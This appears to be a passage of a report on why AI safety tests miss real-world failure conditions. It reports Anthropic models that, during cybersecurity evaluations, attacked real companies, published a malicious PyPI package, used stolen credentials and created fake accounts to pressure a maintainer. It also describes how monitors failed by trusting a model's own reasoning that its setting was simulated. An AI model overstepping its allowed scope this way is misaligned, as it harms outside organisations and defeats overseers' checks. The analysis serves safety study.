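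Jurkovic and colleagues based their review solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe the review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR had much more access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

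Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that it is premature to talk of "verifying" such claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but it is hard to know whether training has just taught the models to do well on those benchmarks.

### A sealed test that was connected to the internet

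In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment. Anthropic then searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during these tests. The models were supposed to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. According to the prompt, they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment, which an outside partner had built, connected to the real internet.

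Anthropic found a fourth incident in August, in records that its first search had missed. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts turned up no others of similar severity. The four incidents began in different ways:

- Claude Opus 4.7 failed to find the flag on its assigned target, then attacked a real company with almost the same name.
- Claude Mythos 5 read that the fictional company's staff would install a software package that did not yet exist. It published a malicious package under that name in PyPI, the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
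- An internal research model lost its target when the machine shut down after 24 hours, and it attacked neighbouring machines on the internet.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried repeatedly to give up, but the command for ending the task did not work.

In July, Anthropic considered the first three incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had been told that everything around them was simulated. In September it revised this view, concluding that the models had been reckless and that some had interpreted the evidence in whatever way allowed them to continue. It also regretted making strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote. It found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task.

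Anthropic had seen no sign of misalignment this severe in its pre-release tests. None of those tests included a cybersecurity exercise with both mixed signals about whether the setting was real and no intended solution within its scope.

### Which variations would have caught it?

The table is an analysis of how well different variations of the original exercise would have represented this condition, not a record of tests that Anthropic ran.

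| Variation | Represents the condition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reword the instructions | No | The network is still sealed |
| Rename the company, move the flag or change the passwords | No | The model can still reach only the exercise |
| State exactly which systems are in scope | No | This removes the ambiguity |
| Add realistic websites and security certificates | Partly | The signals are mixed, but a solvable task gives the model little reason to look elsewhere |
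| Shut down the target during the exercise | Partly | The task becomes impossible, but there is nothing else to attack |
| Combine the previous two and add simulated outside companies | Mostly | Only the real consequences are missing |
| Connect the exercise to the internet | Yes | But it puts real people at risk |

A developer could generate thousands of variants of the first two kinds and learn nothing about this failure, because no rewording could reproduce the state of the network and its contradiction with the prompt. Even a thorough list of conditions would probably have omitted this one, because everyone involved thought the network was sealed.

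The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave models open internet access and disabled some safety filters to find out what they could do, according to its *Incident Report*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs. In the most severe case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it (AISI, 2026). The attack failed. AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, counts 19 instances of unsanctioned action in 122 attempts at two challenges. Testing under realistic conditions revealed this behaviour but also exposed outsiders to it, and AISI no longer provides internet access as standard.

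### Small edits to the real transcripts

After the incidents, Anthropic used small perturbations to find out what the models had been responding to. It replayed each transcript from a chosen point with one piece of evidence changed and recorded what the model did next. The table shows how often Opus 4.7 kept interacting with the real company's system.

| Edit to the transcript | Continued |
|---|---|
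| None | 69% |
| A record showing that the company had existed for years | 67% |
| A banner on the system stating that access is not permitted | 23% |
| A note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

Opus 4.7 already recognised that the company was real, so more evidence of this made no difference. Evidence that it lacked permission made a large one. (Most of the remaining activity under the banner was reading, not altering anything.)

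Mythos 5's behaviour was more worrying. In replays from the point where it was about to commit to the PyPI attack, it wrote that the target might be real about 11% of the time, rising to 88% when signs of a real network were added. But it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without those signs. Evaluators who only asked the model whether its surroundings were real would have recorded a big improvement. Only an unambiguous statement that the host was on the public internet stopped it from using its original route, and in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to upload the package instead.

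The position of an edit also mattered. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a reminder to stay within the task's scope was the last thing it read, but in 40% when the same reminder came three turns earlier. A short test that puts the rule right before the decision would therefore overestimate how well the model follows it during a run lasting many hours.

Context had an even larger effect on how Mythos 5 interpreted evidence. Anthropic showed each result from the incident on its own to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly identified such signs in about 1% of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, but testing it on isolated examples would not have predicted its behaviour.

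The internal research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, and in July Anthropic took this as a tentative sign that newer models respond more appropriately. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If the model had the same independent chance of stopping in every later stretch of ten actions, it would take about 120 actions to have an even chance of stopping. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which case is closer to the truth.

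### Testing and training after the failure

Anthropic has since built the missing test, with an impossible task and a simulated internet. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had written that at least part of the situation was fake. It was right this time, so the results may not show what it would do on the real internet. The automated tester also tries to provoke bad behaviour, which probably raises the rates.

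The comparison between models is uncertain for another reason. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they are aware of being evaluated.

Some evidence suggests that a form of augmentation would have helped. Anthropic had taken existing training tasks, made them impossible by adding a legitimate obstacle, and rewarded the model only for accepting failure. This perturbation changes the right answer in a known way, from completing the task to stopping. Anthropic left these tasks out of the final training of Mythos 5, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and now considers the omission a mistake.

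In a later experiment, training continued from the same midpoint as the released Mythos 5, but with a broader set of such alignment tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the average score fell from about 5.2 at the midpoint to 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The test scenarios were simulated, so this is good evidence of improvement in simulations but weaker evidence about real networks.

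### A pedestrian away from a crosswalk

A fatal car crash in 2018 involved the same kind of omission. A test vehicle operated by Uber struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (2019) found in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The system kept changing its classification and discarded the record of her earlier movement each time, so it did not predict that she would cross the car's path. Its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

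Testers could have represented this condition by moving a simulated pedestrian 100 metres down the road from a crosswalk, but not by darkening, tilting or blurring images of people on crosswalks. The change is easy to make, but only a tester who questions the assumption that people cross at crosswalks would think of it.

The car's fallback was a human operator who was supposed to watch the road and take over. The board found that she was looking at her phone, and named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It also criticised Uber for inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators.

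### What safety-case guidance adds to test results

Safety-case guidance requires a separate justification for generalising from test results. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. Passed tests are evidence, and the assumption that their results generalise belongs in the argument, where a reviewer can challenge it.

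In aviation or nuclear power, engineers can often validate a system against a fixed specification and rely on the result until the design changes. Lee and colleagues explain that this works badly for AI because developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, the model's behaviour varies with the prompt, and a supplier may update the model without telling the company that built a product on it. They therefore want the safety case to be updated continually with results from testing and from monitoring in use.

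Barrett and colleagues recommend that a safety case describe the system and its surroundings, justify how long its conclusion will hold, and explain what observations would overturn it. For the car camera, the description would include the operational design domain. A developer might also state that the safety case lapses if the camera supplier changes the sensor or the car disengages more than a set number of times per thousand kilometres.

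Staged release gathers evidence from deployment while limiting the harm if the safety argument is wrong. A winter of supervised journeys without a failure in one Norwegian town gives an upper bound on the failure rate for that town only. The next town may have steeper roads or different snow clearance, so the developer would need to supervise the car there too before relying on the same bound. Staged release is safe only if the supervision works, as the Tempe crash shows.

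### How well does monitoring work?

Monitoring is meant to catch the conditions that tests missed. Anthropic checked whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. Auto mode, a safeguard in its programming tool Claude Code, examines each action before the model carries it out. An offline monitor, a language model instructed to look for dangerous behaviour, reads the record afterwards.

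| Incident | Actions auto mode would have blocked | Actions the offline monitor flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | about 1% |
| Opus 4.7 | 55% | about 50% |
| Internal research model | 7% | Some, after the model described the harm |

The offline monitor failed on the most serious incident because it relied on the statement in Mythos 5's reasoning that everything was simulated. When Anthropic gave the monitor only the instructions, actions and results, without the reasoning, the share of actions it flagged rose to about 50%. The monitor's errors were therefore not independent of the model's, so multiplying their separate failure rates would greatly underestimate the chance of both failing together.

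Auto mode had a different weakness. It is instructed to allow normal cybersecurity exercises, and the research model's attack looked like one. The classifiers that screen Anthropic's public models for cyberattacks would have stopped all three runs, but they react to the opening instructions of such exercises, before the model has done anything wrong. Anthropic switches them off for cybersecurity tests because those tests trigger so many alarms.

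Anthropic's newest monitors block attempts to leave a test environment, and they caught these behaviours reliably. But Anthropic built them after the incidents, so they were tested on a failure they were designed to catch, much like a network tested on the same kind of noise it was trained with.

Anthropic also now halts a test if the model unexpectedly reaches the internet. This check covers only one condition, but it enforces a stated operating limit directly and works whether or not the model, or a monitor reading its reasoning, identifies the network as real.
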